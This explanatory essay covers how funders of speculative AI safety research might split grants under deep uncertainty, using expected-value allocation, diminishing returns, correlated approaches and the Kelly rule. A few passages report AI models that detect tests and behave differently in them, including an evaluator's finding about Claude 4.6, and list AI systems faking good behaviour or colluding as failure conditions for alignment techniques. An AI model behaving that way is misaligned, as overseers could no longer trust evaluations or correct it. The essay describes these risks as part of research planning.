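# How funders should size bets on speculative AI safety research under deep uncertainty

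## What does a funder of speculative AI safety research bet, and on what?

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for it. Much of it is engineering with a fair chance of working. Some of it is speculative, meaning that it will probably fail but would be worth a great deal if it succeeded. Funders must decide how much to give a speculative project when nobody knows its chances of success. Economists, gamblers and investors have devised several rules for sizing a bet, but these can lead to different amounts for the same project.

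*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) divides the field into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling those systems after release, and preparing society for the failures that get through. Much of the work concerns alignment, which UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes as the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with humans still able to oversee and control them. Most people who work on alignment make small adjustments to the behavior of existing models, and the more speculative research lies outside that work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey from Arb Research, loosely estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on such adjustments.

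### Three long shots

One such bet is on alignment theory. Resolution, a nonprofit whose founders come from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus, wants principled reasons to trust a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work) before anyone trains one. It hopes to find them in a better science of how neural networks learn and in asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behavior falls to a tolerable level once training time and data are large enough. Such guarantees have been proved for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so Resolution plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring training practice as close to those assumptions as it can. Its founders describe the program as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and say they know of no approach that is highly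 likely to succeed on its own.

Another is the attempt to understand neural networks completely, by tracing the internal circuits that produce each behavior. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" but argues for trying because the benefit would be so large. A commenter replied that the goal looks unattainable, since an AI system takes in more of the world's detail than any human can hold, but that most of this work should stay in the overall portfolio anyway. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, disappointed with progress, including its own, dropped ambitious reverse-engineering for problems on which it can measure success sooner.

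A newer line of research is "Scientist AI", a system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals. Its designers would train it to estimate the probability of events and would never reward it for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument depends on assumptions that LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, still proposes to test by experiment. It also does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built on the predictor. In an interview with Bengio, 80,000 Hours (2026) summarized the objections of critics, who doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

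As that last objection suggests, a grant in any of the three lines pays off only if several things go right together. A fairly promising theory might have a 40% chance of being correct, a 50% chance of being ready in time if it is correct, and a 50% chance of being adopted by AI companies if it is ready. Together, these give it a 10% chance of making a difference. Even if it does, the grant may not have been needed. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a researcher, Alice, who works on a question that ten other teams are also pursuing. If they would have found her results without her, the grant to Alice achieved little.

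Funders still make these bets, and some are large. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced $160 million for Resolution, the funder's largest AI safety grant. It expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The bet also uses resources that are harder to count than money. Coefficient Giving spends its grantmakers' time, which it calls the main limit on its impact, and Resolution's founders admit that they may draw experienced researchers away from other new organizations.

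### Two decisions and their vocabulary

A funder of such work has two decisions to make, and the theory of betting applies differently to each.

A funder's first bet is how to divide grants among research approaches. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a request for proposals in technical AI safety, covered 21 research areas, and money given to one was unavailable to the others. Opinions on the areas' merits differed from the start. One commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI safety*, the forum post about the call, expected little from the area for "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" and wished the call had put more weight on alignment generally.

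The second decision is how to invest the money that the funder has not yet granted, in shares, bonds or cash. An investment that does well gives the funder more money to grant next year. The return on a grant is knowledge or reduced danger, and the money is gone however the research turns out. So putting 20% of an endowment into one company's shares is not a bet of the same size as putting 20% of a grant budget into one laboratory, even though the percentages match.

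Both decisions borrow their vocabulary from gambling and finance.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bankroll | All the money a funder can still give or invest | $40 million for grants and $60 million in investments make a bankroll of $100 million |
| Bet size | The share of the bankroll, or of the grant budget, on one project or asset | $5 million out of $100 million is a bet size of 5% |
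| Odds | What a winning bet pays per dollar staked | At 3 to 1, a winning $1 million stake comes back with $3 million on top |
| Edge | The average profit per dollar staked | A 30% chance of winning at 3 to 1 gives 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, or 20 cents on the dollar |
| Expected value | The average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability | A 10% chance of $50 million, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5 million |
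| Utility | How good a result is, as distinct from its amount in money | If every doubling is equally good, going from $50 million to $100 million adds as much utility as going from $100 million to $200 million |
| Expected utility | The same weighted average, over utility instead of money | With that utility, a coin flip between $50 million and $200 million is exactly as good as a sure $100 million, though its expected value is $125 million |
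| Curvature (η) | How fast the value of extra money falls as spending rises | At η = 0 every dollar does equal good; at η = 1 (logarithmic utility) doubling the spending halves the good that the next dollar does |

The value of a research result has to mean something like how much safer it makes the world, and nobody has a unit for that. A roulette player can read the posted odds and work out the chance of each number by counting the slots, but a funder of alignment theory has to estimate both the chance of success and the value of success by judgment.

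### Known odds and unknown odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody knows this, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and there is no group of similar instances to count.

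Knight still saw a use for calculation under uncertainty. Knight observed that someone deciding a single case turns an opinion into a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and treats it like any other probability. A grantmaker who says that a project has a 30% chance of success does this. Knight also noted that when a person makes many judgments, the errors partly cancel, so people should rarely treat a decision as wholly isolated unless it stakes a whole fortune or a life. A funder with 200 grants gets some benefit from this cancelling, but less than it would from 200 independent grants if most of them rest on the same picture of how AI goes wrong, because a mistake in that picture would undermine all the grants that rest on it.

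The modern term is deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. Any one of these conditions is enough, and all three apply to AI safety.

Funders of work on extreme AI risk hold incompatible threat models, or accounts of how harm would come about. Campos and Schiff describe one camp that expects language models to become good enough to automate safety research, and another that thinks this will fail and may backfire, and would rather halt advanced AI development until a technical solution is in sight. The first camp would rate a grant for automated alignment research as excellent, while the second would rate it as close to worthless. The evidence also does little to settle the probabilities.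 Competent researchers looked at the same few years of interpretability results, and some committed further to the field while others left it.

Funders sometimes cannot tell whether success would be good or bad. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI. Critics say that the money sped up AI progress and so raised the danger. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that Open Philanthropy may have gained some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy called this kind of doubt "sign uncertainty" and said that it was often reason enough not to prioritize a goal. For example, a success certain to do 10 units of good is worth 10, but a 40% chance that it would do 10 units of harm instead lowers its expected value to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

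The data that would do most to narrow such disputes come late or never. As Campos and Schiff point out, human extinction would happen once and leave no one to learn from it. If it does not happen, it will be hard to tell which grants helped prevent it. Environmental funders can measure water quality or carbon dioxide emissions, but AI safety funders must rely on indirect signs, and their choice of signs depends on the threat model they already hold. Laboratory tests of AI systems are of limited help. Casper and colleagues report persistent gaps between test results and real-world behavior, and some models now detect tests and behave differently in them. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

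Funders do get some feedback. Incidents of misuse are now common enough to count, and in some areas, such as keeping child abuse material out of training data, Casper and colleagues judge that the science is fairly mature and the obstacle is adoption. Interpretability researchers can check whether a proposed circuit accounts for a model's behavior, and the circuits they find have become much simpler since 2022. A funder can use such checks to tell whether a project is moving toward its own goal, but not whether reaching that goal would prevent a catastrophe.

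Some early bets have paid off, at least by intermediate measures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant made in 2019 to a students' side project, when the funder's AI safety grants "felt highly speculative". The project became MATS, a training program that now takes cohorts of around 100 scholars and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is encouraging, but one success that a funder chose after the fact for its own annual letter is weak evidence of how often such grants succeed.

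### One hundred million dollars and three approaches

Suppose, as a simplification, that a foundation has $100 million to grant and three rival approaches to fund, A, B and C. Its staff believe that exactly one of them will work, and they give A a 50% chance, B a 30% chance and C a 20% chance. Only money spent on the right approach does good, and more money does more good, though perhaps not in proportion. The foundation could put everything on A, split the money equally, match the split to the probabilities, or do something else.

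Real research is messier than this example. The three chances add up to 100%, which leaves no room for every approach to fail, a possibility Resolution's founders take seriously. A, B and C are also strict rivals, whereas the founders expect partial success in one area to fill gaps left by partial success in another. Finally, the percentages are opinions, and an equally competent staff with a different threat model might have given A 20% and C 50%.

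Three families of rules offer an answer:

- **Expected-value maximization:** choose the division with the highest average result, weighting each possible result by its probability and measuring it in money or in utility.
- **The Kelly rule:** bet the share of the bankroll that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and with it the rate at which the bankroll grows over many rounds.
- **Limits on ruin:** rule out any bet with more than a set chance of a loss from which the bettor cannot recover, and choose among the bets that remain.

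Gamblers and investors can use any of the three unchanged, because they can put their winnings into the next bet. The foundation will not get its $100 million back, even if it picks the right approach.

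## How does expected-value maximization divide money among research approaches?

To divide its $100 million among the three rival approaches by expected value, the foundation needs to know how much good each further dollar does. Suppose every dollar spent on the right approach does one unit of good, no matter how much has already been spent. A dollar for A then has an expected value of 0.5 units, a dollar for B 0.3 and a dollar for C 0.2. Moving a dollar from B or C to A always raises the expected total, so A should get all $100 million. This holds however small A's lead is. With chances of 34%, 33% and 33%, the foundation would still give A everything and accept a 66% chance of achieving nothing.

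Brian Tomasik (2013), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, argues that donors who want to do the most good should usually give everything to the charity with the highest expected value. Many donors would rather spread their gifts. He thinks they are carrying over the caution they use with their own money, which makes sense there because meeting basic needs matters more to them than a small chance of a second mansion. The same caution does not belong in charity, because sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if it does not feel that way to the donor.

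The argument is sound if returns are constant, but they seldom stay constant for long. As Tomasik concedes, a charity uses its first dollars to hire its best people and take on its most important projects. Returns probably fall faster in research, since a field may have only a handful of people able to do the work.

### The allocation formula

A common way to describe falling returns is to let the value of spending s on the right approach be

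s^(1−η) / (1−η)

where η is the curvature. The next dollar then does s^(−η) units of good. At η = 0 this is always 1, which is the case of constant returns. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm of s takes its place, and the next dollar does 1/s units of good. In general, doubling the spending multiplies the value of the next dollar by 2^(−η).

The foundation wants the split with the highest expected value. At that split, it cannot gain by moving a dollar from one approach to another, so the expected value of the next dollar must be the same everywhere. For an approach with probability p, that value is p × s^(−η). Setting it equal to a common number λ and solving for s gives s = (p/λ)^(1/η). Since λ only scales all the amounts up or down together until they use up the budget, each approach's share is

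p^(1/η) / (the sum of p^(1/η) over all approaches)

At η = 2, for example, 1/η is one half, so the foundation takes the square roots of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are 0.707, 0.548 and 0.447. These add up to 1.702, so A's share is 0.707/1.702, or 42%.

| Curvature (η) | A (50% chance) | B (30% chance) | C (20% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.38 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
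| 2 | 42% | 32% | 26% |

The foundation is risk-neutral in every row, so it cares only about the average amount of good it does. It spreads its money because the fiftieth million spent on A does less good in expectation than the first million spent on B, even though B is less likely to be right. Maximizing expected value therefore gives a funder little guidance on how far to diversify without a value for η. At η = 1, each approach's share of the money equals its probability of being right. The Kelly rule gives a gambler the same split for a different reason.

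The formula is easier to use on real research because only the ratios of the probabilities matter. If the foundation thinks there is a 60% chance that all three approaches will fail, their chances of success drop to 20%, 12% and 8%, but their shares of the money stay the same. Such pessimism is a reason to consider spending the money on something else, but it does not favor one approach over another.

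The approaches also need not be equally valuable. If success with approach i would be worth v times as much, its probability p becomes p × v in the formula. Suppose C would be worth three times as much as A or B, perhaps because it would still work on far more capable systems. C then enters the formula as 0.6, compared with 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. With constant returns, C would get the whole budget despite being the least likely to work. At η = 0.38 it would get 56%, with 35% for A and 9% for B, and at η = 1 it would get 43%. This is the expected-value case for speculative research, and it depends heavily on the factor of three, which is as much a matter of opinion as the probabilities.

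The formula also gives some money to every approach with any chance of success, including ones that nobody should fund, because the first dollar spent on an approach is infinitely valuable at any η above zero. The foundation can correct for this by counting what others already spend and by recognizing that a project may need a certain sum before it can achieve anything.

### What is known about η

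The best-known estimate of η comes from outside AI safety. In 2021, Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 to model the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose picks mostly prevent deaths from disease in poor countries. At that value, doubling the funding lowers the value of the next dollar by 23%. These charities mostly buy and deliver goods in bulk. Open Philanthropy expected returns to fall faster in research and advocacy, which depend more on people, and its prior for those was closer to logarithmic returns (η = 1).

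Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, explain the difference with two hypothetical charities. One distributes bednets. Its first $10 million does 1,100 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and its next $10 million does 1,000 times as much, because it can move on to a place with only slightly less malaria. The other looks for new malaria treatments. Its multiple falls from 2,000 on the first $10 million to 500 on the next, because there may be too few specialists to hire. Fitting the formula above to these invented numbers gives an η of about 0.07 for the bednets and 0.68 for the research. These values aren't evidence of the true η, but they reflect a contrast that two experienced grantmakers thought plausible.

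There is also a theoretical reason to expect a curve of this shape. *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that if a funder works through opportunities from best to worst, and their quality follows a power law, with a few excellent ones and ever more mediocre ones, then η is constant along the whole list. A commenter gave a short proof. If the amount of money that can do at least x units of good per dollar is proportional to x^(−α), then the good done by the next dollar is proportional to total spending raised to the power −1/α, so η = 1/α.

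A grantmaker might be able to estimate η by asking how much more the foundation could spend if it halved its funding bar, the least expected good per dollar at which it will make a grant. If it could spend twice as much, η is 1; if about six times as much, η is 0.38; if only 41% more, η is 2. A grantmaker in a field with few competent applicants may find the last answer the most familiar. However, the post assumes the power law partly because it makes the mathematics easy.

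Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a separate case for logarithmic returns to research in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. A problem, in this model, has a fixed difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves it. Nobody knows D, even to within a factor of ten. As a rough approximation, Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale between x, the least that could plausibly be enough, and y, the most that could be needed. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

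log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If x is $1 million and y is $1 billion, the chance of success is one third at $10 million and two thirds at $100 million. Returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same amount to the chance of success, here 10 percentage points, whether the doubling costs $1 million or $400 million. An extra $1 million adds about 1.4 percentage points at $10 million and 0.14 at $100 million.

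The logarithm follows from the even spread, so the argument depends on that assumption. Cotton-Barratt names cases where it fails. A problem may include a large, predictable amount of routine work, so that no spending below the cost of that work could succeed, or there may be a slow method that is certain to work at a known price. If the problem may be impossible to solve at any price, the funder multiplies the chance of success by the probability that a solution exists. The foundation's 50%, 30% and 20% already serve this purpose.

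The lower limit x can make it better to fund fewer approaches when the budget is small. Suppose returns are logarithmic but each approach needs some minimum funding before it has any chance. With a minimum of $1 million each, the best split of the $100 million is still 50/30/20. With a minimum of $10 million, the foundation does better to drop C and give A $62.5 million and B $37.5 million. With a minimum of $20 million, it does best to give everything to A. So if a laboratory has to reach a certain size before it can do anything useful, a funder may have good reason to concentrate its money even when returns fall steeply later on.

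Nobody has published a measured value of η for AI safety research, and it would be hard to measure one without a unit of output. A funder can still estimate η by guessing how much doubling a year's research spending would raise its output. If the guess is 23%, for instance, then η is 0.7, and the split between A, B and C is 57/28/15. Values from 0.38 to 1 all seem defensible, and the higher ones seem more suitable for work that depends on rare specialists.

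A funder does not need to know η precisely. If the true value is 0.38 and the foundation spreads its money too widely, splitting it 50/30/20, the loss is equivalent to about 5% of its budget. If the true value is 1 and it concentrates its money too much, splitting it 74/19/7, the loss is equivalent to about 14%. Spreading too widely therefore loses less, at least while the start-up costs of each approach are small.

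### Does a small donor face the same curve?

The analysis so far has assumed that the foundation is the only funder. Most donors are small compared with the causes they support, which seems to restore the case for putting everything on one approach. Someone who gives $100,000 to a field that already receives $100 million raises the total by 0.1%. Even with logarithmic returns, the last of those dollars does only 0.1% less good than the first, so the donor can treat returns as constant.

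This donor should choose the approach where the next dollar does the most good, even if another approach is more likely to work. Suppose returns are logarithmic and other funders already spend $60 million on A, $10 million on B and $10 million on C. The expected value of the next dollar is then the approach's probability of working divided by its current funding. This is 0.3/10 for B, 0.2/10 for C and 0.5/60 for A. The first $5 million of new money should therefore go to B, and the next $35 million should be split between B and C in a ratio of 3 to 2. A should get nothing until the new money passes $40 million. A foundation with $100 million to add would give $30 million to A, $44 million to B and $26 million to C, bringing total funding from all sources to a 50/30/20 split.

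A small donor can thus be right to back a single long shot, but only if they account for what other donors are giving. If twenty donors with $1 million each see that B is underfunded and all give to it at once, B gets $20 million, although the best split was $14 million for B and $6 million for C. To reach that split, they would need to coordinate, or at least give one after another and check the running totals.

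Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also used the same reasoning to argue for larger gambles in a 2020 Twitter thread on the Kelly rule. He imagined having $100,000 and one chance to make a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Someone with logarithmic utility for their own wealth would stake about $10,000. Bankman-Fried preferred to stake about $50,000. He reasoned that he would give the winnings away, and that the world's problems are on the scale of trillions of dollars, so a few million dollars more or less would hardly change how much good the next dollar could do.

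The value of the next dollar depends on how much a cause already receives and how fast its opportunities run out, so the trillions are the wrong measure. A huge problem can have very few good projects to fund. A winning stake of $50,000 would have paid $500 million. Giving that to a field that had been receiving $100 million would have multiplied its funding by six, and with logarithmic returns the last dollar would have done a sixth as much good as the first. A donor who wins that much is no longer small. The size of the world's problems doesn't show that the bet was good, though it might have been, since a 10% chance of $500 million is worth a great deal even at sharply falling returns.

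A more general objection applies even to donors who stay small. Paul Christiano (2013), in *Risk-aversion and investment (for altruists)*, calls the small-donor argument a "knee-jerk response" and rejects it because it assumes that a cause's other funding stays the same when one donor wins or loses. But donors hold similar investments, and people tend to give in proportion to their income. If the market does 10% better, charities can expect about 10% more money, whether a cause has a million donors or one.

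Suppose 1,000 donors fund a field, each with $100,000 invested in the same shares. If the shares lose half their value, the field's funding falls from $100 million to $50 million, and with logarithmic returns an additional dollar does twice as much good as before. A donor who had kept cash would still have the full $100,000 when it was most useful. Each donor should therefore judge a market risk as if deciding for the whole $100 million. Being small justifies taking more risk only when other donors don't share that risk, as with a start-up whose success depends little on the market.

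Donations seem to move with markets. Tomasik quotes figures for 2008–2009, when the market fell by 38%, gifts to Yale by 28% and individual gifts to MIT by 32%. These figures are weak evidence about funders of AI safety because they cover only two American universities in one crash. Neither Tomasik nor Christiano concludes that altruists should be as cautious as ordinary investors. Tomasik expects the value of additional money to fall much more slowly for a charity than for a person. Christiano calls logarithmic returns a fairly conservative assumption for altruistic projects and suspects that returns diminish more slowly than that in most causes.

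The objection applies much more strongly to investments than to grants. If a program in alignment theory fails, other donors still have the money they would have given to other approaches. But research funders share a different risk, because they read the same papers and trust the same advisers. If this leads them all to fund A, the field would be left with nothing if A failed, so a small donor does more good by giving to B.

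### Pooling many causes

Being able to choose among many causes restores some of the case for boldness. Returns may fall steeply within each cause, but a donor who runs out of good projects in one can move to another, so returns fall more slowly across all the causes combined.

A simple model shows how much more slowly returns diminish across a pool of causes than within one. Many equally important causes already receive $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and so on from others, with logarithmic returns in each. A new donor starts with the most neglected cause and brings every cause it funds up to the same total, L million dollars. This takes about L²/2 million dollars, so doubling L requires four times the budget. The next dollar does 1/L units of good, so quadrupling the budget halves the value of the next dollar. Within a single cause, doubling the funding would halve it. The pool therefore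 has a curvature of 0.5, compared with 1 for each cause in it.

The flattening comes from new causes opening up as the budget grows; having many causes is not enough. If the donor funds ten identical causes from the first dollar, splitting the money ten ways repeats the same curve ten times, and η stays at 1. A real funder's gain from pooling depends on how quickly it can find new causes nearly as good as its current ones.

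Tomasik is pessimistic on this point. He had taken years to find a few charities with budgets of around $1 million that he thought exceptional. With $1 billion, he would need hundreds of them and would have to rely on staff whose choices differed from his own. He guessed that $1 billion would be worth at most 300 to 500 times as much as $1 million, rather than 1,000 times. Yet at the upper limit of his guess, η would be only about 0.10 to 0.17, meaning that returns would diminish far more slowly than anyone proposes for a single field of research.

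Berger and Favaloro describe how a large funder that funds all its causes from one budget should start with the best opportunities and work down to a common bar for cost-effectiveness. When the funder's wealth changes, the bar moves, and spending changes most on approaches whose returns diminish slowly. Halving the bar roughly sextuples the right amount to spend on an approach with η = 0.38, but only doubles it for one with η = 1. A foundation whose assets double should expect most of the new money to go to approaches that scale well. In AI safety, that might mean large experiments on existing models, while a theory program that has already hired everyone suitable grows much less.

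A foundation that funds only AI safety still benefits from pooling, though less than one that also buys bednets. Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas were such a pool. Returns to the whole program would have fallen more slowly than returns to any single area if the areas drew on different specialists, but only slightly more slowly if they all competed for the same few hundred people.

### Approaches that succeed or fail together

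So far A, B and C have been strict rivals. Where approaches overlap, the overlap changes how much a second one is worth.

Suppose that a single success is enough to make AI safe, and that approach A has a 50% chance of working and approach B has a 30% chance. If B works only where A fails, funding both gives an 80% chance that at least one works. If their chances are independent, funding both gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. If B works only where A also works, funding both gives 50%, so B adds nothing, even though its own chance of working is 30% in all three cases.

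The best split between two approaches, A and B, depends on how their successes overlap. Suppose A has a 50% chance of working if it gets the whole budget, B has a 30% chance, and each chance grows with the square root of the money spent (η = 0.5). If A and B are rivals, so that at most one can work, A should get 74% of the money and B 26%. If they are independent, B's share falls to 11%, because B will sometimes succeed where A does too. If B can work only where A does, it should get nothing. A funder choosing a second bet should therefore ask how likely it is to work if the first fails. An approach with a 20% chance of working, all of it in cases where A fails, adds more to A than one with a 40% chance that works only where A does.

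Safety engineers often rely on defense in depth, which means stacking several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai (2025) apply this idea to alignment in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, using the example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the protections are useless. Even a small correlation can greatly increase the risk. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten at once, the chance of total failure is at least 1%, a hundred million times higher than under independence.

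Dung and Mai then examine seven alignment techniques and judge whether each might fail under seven conditions:

- Developers will not pay the cost of safety, such as weaker performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Systems learn early in training to fake good behavior.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
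- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- Systems carry the lessons of alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they prefer | 5 of 7 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers by written principles | 6 of 7 |
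| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 of 7 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 of 7, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal patterns that stand for concepts such as honesty, and adjust them | 2 of 7 |
| Scientist AI | A system predicts and explains without pursuing goals | 1 of 7, and 2 unclear |
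| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then uses the result to train a stronger one | 2 of 7 |

The first three techniques in the table are cheap and fit current training methods, but five of the seven conditions threaten all three at once. A funder who backed all three would be much less diversified than the number of grants suggests. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. Representation engineering may miss a system that fakes good behavior, but debate may catch it. Representation engineering covers most of debate's weaknesses, and only dangerous generalization from training threatens both. Dung and Mai conclude that funders should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others to a more reliable one that fails when they do.

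A funder should not put these counts into a formula. They are judgments by two researchers who call their analysis exploratory, and the seven conditions are neither equally likely nor equally dangerous. Some entries are also doubtful, such as the one in Dung and Mai's table that marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to faked behavior or collusion, though they write that it may be prone to both. Scientist AI has few listed weaknesses, but one is serious, because Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and companies under competitive pressure may not use it. They see this as a reason for public funding, and a foundation could justify its own funding the same way. A grantmaker can still use their method of listing the conditions that would make each approach fail and checking which ones recur across approaches.

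Other approaches depend on each other. Resolution's plan, for example, pairs proofs of safety with the engineering needed to make them apply to real training, and either half is worth much less without the other. Suppose the theory would have a 10% chance of success with the whole budget and the engineering 80%, that each chance again grows with the square root of the money spent on it, and that only joint success counts. If the two chances are independent, the best split is even, which gives a 4% chance of joint success. The formula for rivals, applied to the same figures, would give the engineering 98% of the money and cut that chance to about 1%.

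The even split holds however unlikely the theory is to succeed, because doubling either half's chance of success doubles the chance that both succeed. In a pair like this, the weaker half should lose its funding only if more money would no longer improve its chances, or if someone else is already paying for it. AI companies have their own reasons to pay for engineering, so a foundation may do best to put nearly all its money into the theory, even though the theory is more likely to fail.

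## What is the Kelly rule and what does it guarantee?

Suppose a gambler thinks runners A, B and C have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of winning a race. Under the Kelly rule, the gambler should split the money between them 50/30/20, just as the foundation should if returns to research are logarithmic. The gambler should do this because each round's result multiplies the money available for the next, so a large enough loss can outweigh many wins.

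The Kelly rule came out of information theory. Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, and John Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs, wanted to know what that rate was worth to someone acting on messages that contain errors. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before the betting closes. The teams are evenly matched, so every bet pays even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler stakes everything and doubles the bankroll each time. But if the wire sometimes errs, staking everything eventually ends in bankruptcy, so the gambler has to stake a smaller share.

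Kelly showed that when the gambler bets the best share of the bankroll, its growth rate in doublings per bet equals Shannon's transmission rate in bits per message. A wire that is right 60% of the time transmits about 0.029 bits per message, so the bankroll doubles about every 34 bets.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a bet pays b to 1, wins with chance p and loses with chance q = 1 − p. The gambler stakes the same share f of the bankroll in every round. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, in any order, the starting bankroll has grown by a factor of

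(1 + bf)^W × (1 − f)^L

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Over many rounds the proportion of wins settles near p, so the average change in the logarithm per round, which is the growth rate, settles near

G(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)

G is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f). Multiplying out, and using p + q = 1, gives pb − q = bf. The best share is therefore

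f* = p − q/b

In *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, Ziemba and MacLean (2011) write the same formula as edge divided by odds, or (pb − q)/b. If the edge is zero or negative, the gambler should not bet.

The logarithm appears only because each bet multiplies the bankroll. Kelly insisted that it had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. This share makes the bankroll grow fastest even for a gambler with no particular feelings about wealth.

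For an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the formula gives 0.6 − 0.4/1, or 20% of the bankroll. The table compares this with other stakes for a gambler who starts with $1,000 and plays 100 rounds. The median result is 60 wins.

| Share staked each round | Growth rate per round | Bankroll after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average bankroll over all possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (half Kelly) | 1.5% | $4,500 | $7,200 |
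| 20% (Kelly) | 2.0% | $7,500 | $50,500 |
| 40% (double Kelly) | −0.2% | $780 | $2.2 million |
| 100% | Certain ruin in the long run | $0 | $83 billion |

At a 40% stake, the gambler slowly loses money even though the bet is favorable. A win followed by a loss multiplies the bankroll by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, compared with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 at a 20% stake, and the gambler doesn't win often enough to make up for the larger loss. The long-run growth rate falls to zero at a stake of about 39%.

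The average still rises with every increase in the stake, because a few extremely lucky runs pull it up. A gambler who stakes everything for ten rounds ends with an average of $6,192, against $1,480 for the Kelly bettor. But that gambler has only a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of winning all ten rounds and ending with just over $1 million, and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

### Why long shots get small stakes

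Speculative research is more like a long shot, such as a bet that has a 10% chance of returning twenty times the stake and otherwise returns nothing. This bet doubles the stake on average, so its edge is five times that of the 60% coin. The payout includes the original stake, so b is 19, and the Kelly stake is 0.1 − 0.9/19, or 5.3% of the bankroll.

The stake has to be small because long losing streaks are common. The chance of losing 20 rounds in a row is 12%. A gambler who stakes 5.3% of the bankroll each round still has 34% of it after such a streak, while one who stakes 20% has about 1%. Even at the best stake, the bankroll grows by only 2.1% a round, barely faster than with the coin.

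Tepelyan and Lam (2026) note in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* that the Kelly stake is always smaller than the chance of winning, p, however large the prize, because the formula subtracts a positive amount from p. With a 10% chance, a hundredfold return justifies a stake of 9.1%, and no return justifies 10%. This is why the logarithmic bettor in Bankman-Fried's example stakes only about a tenth of the bankroll.

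The Kelly stake can be very small even when the edge is large, as some lotteries show. A lottery player can sometimes get a large edge by choosing unpopular numbers, because fewer people would share the jackpot. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a case with an edge of 82.7%, where the Kelly stake for someone with $10 million was 65 one-dollar tickets. Even with that edge, the player would need millions of years to have a high probability of a large gain.

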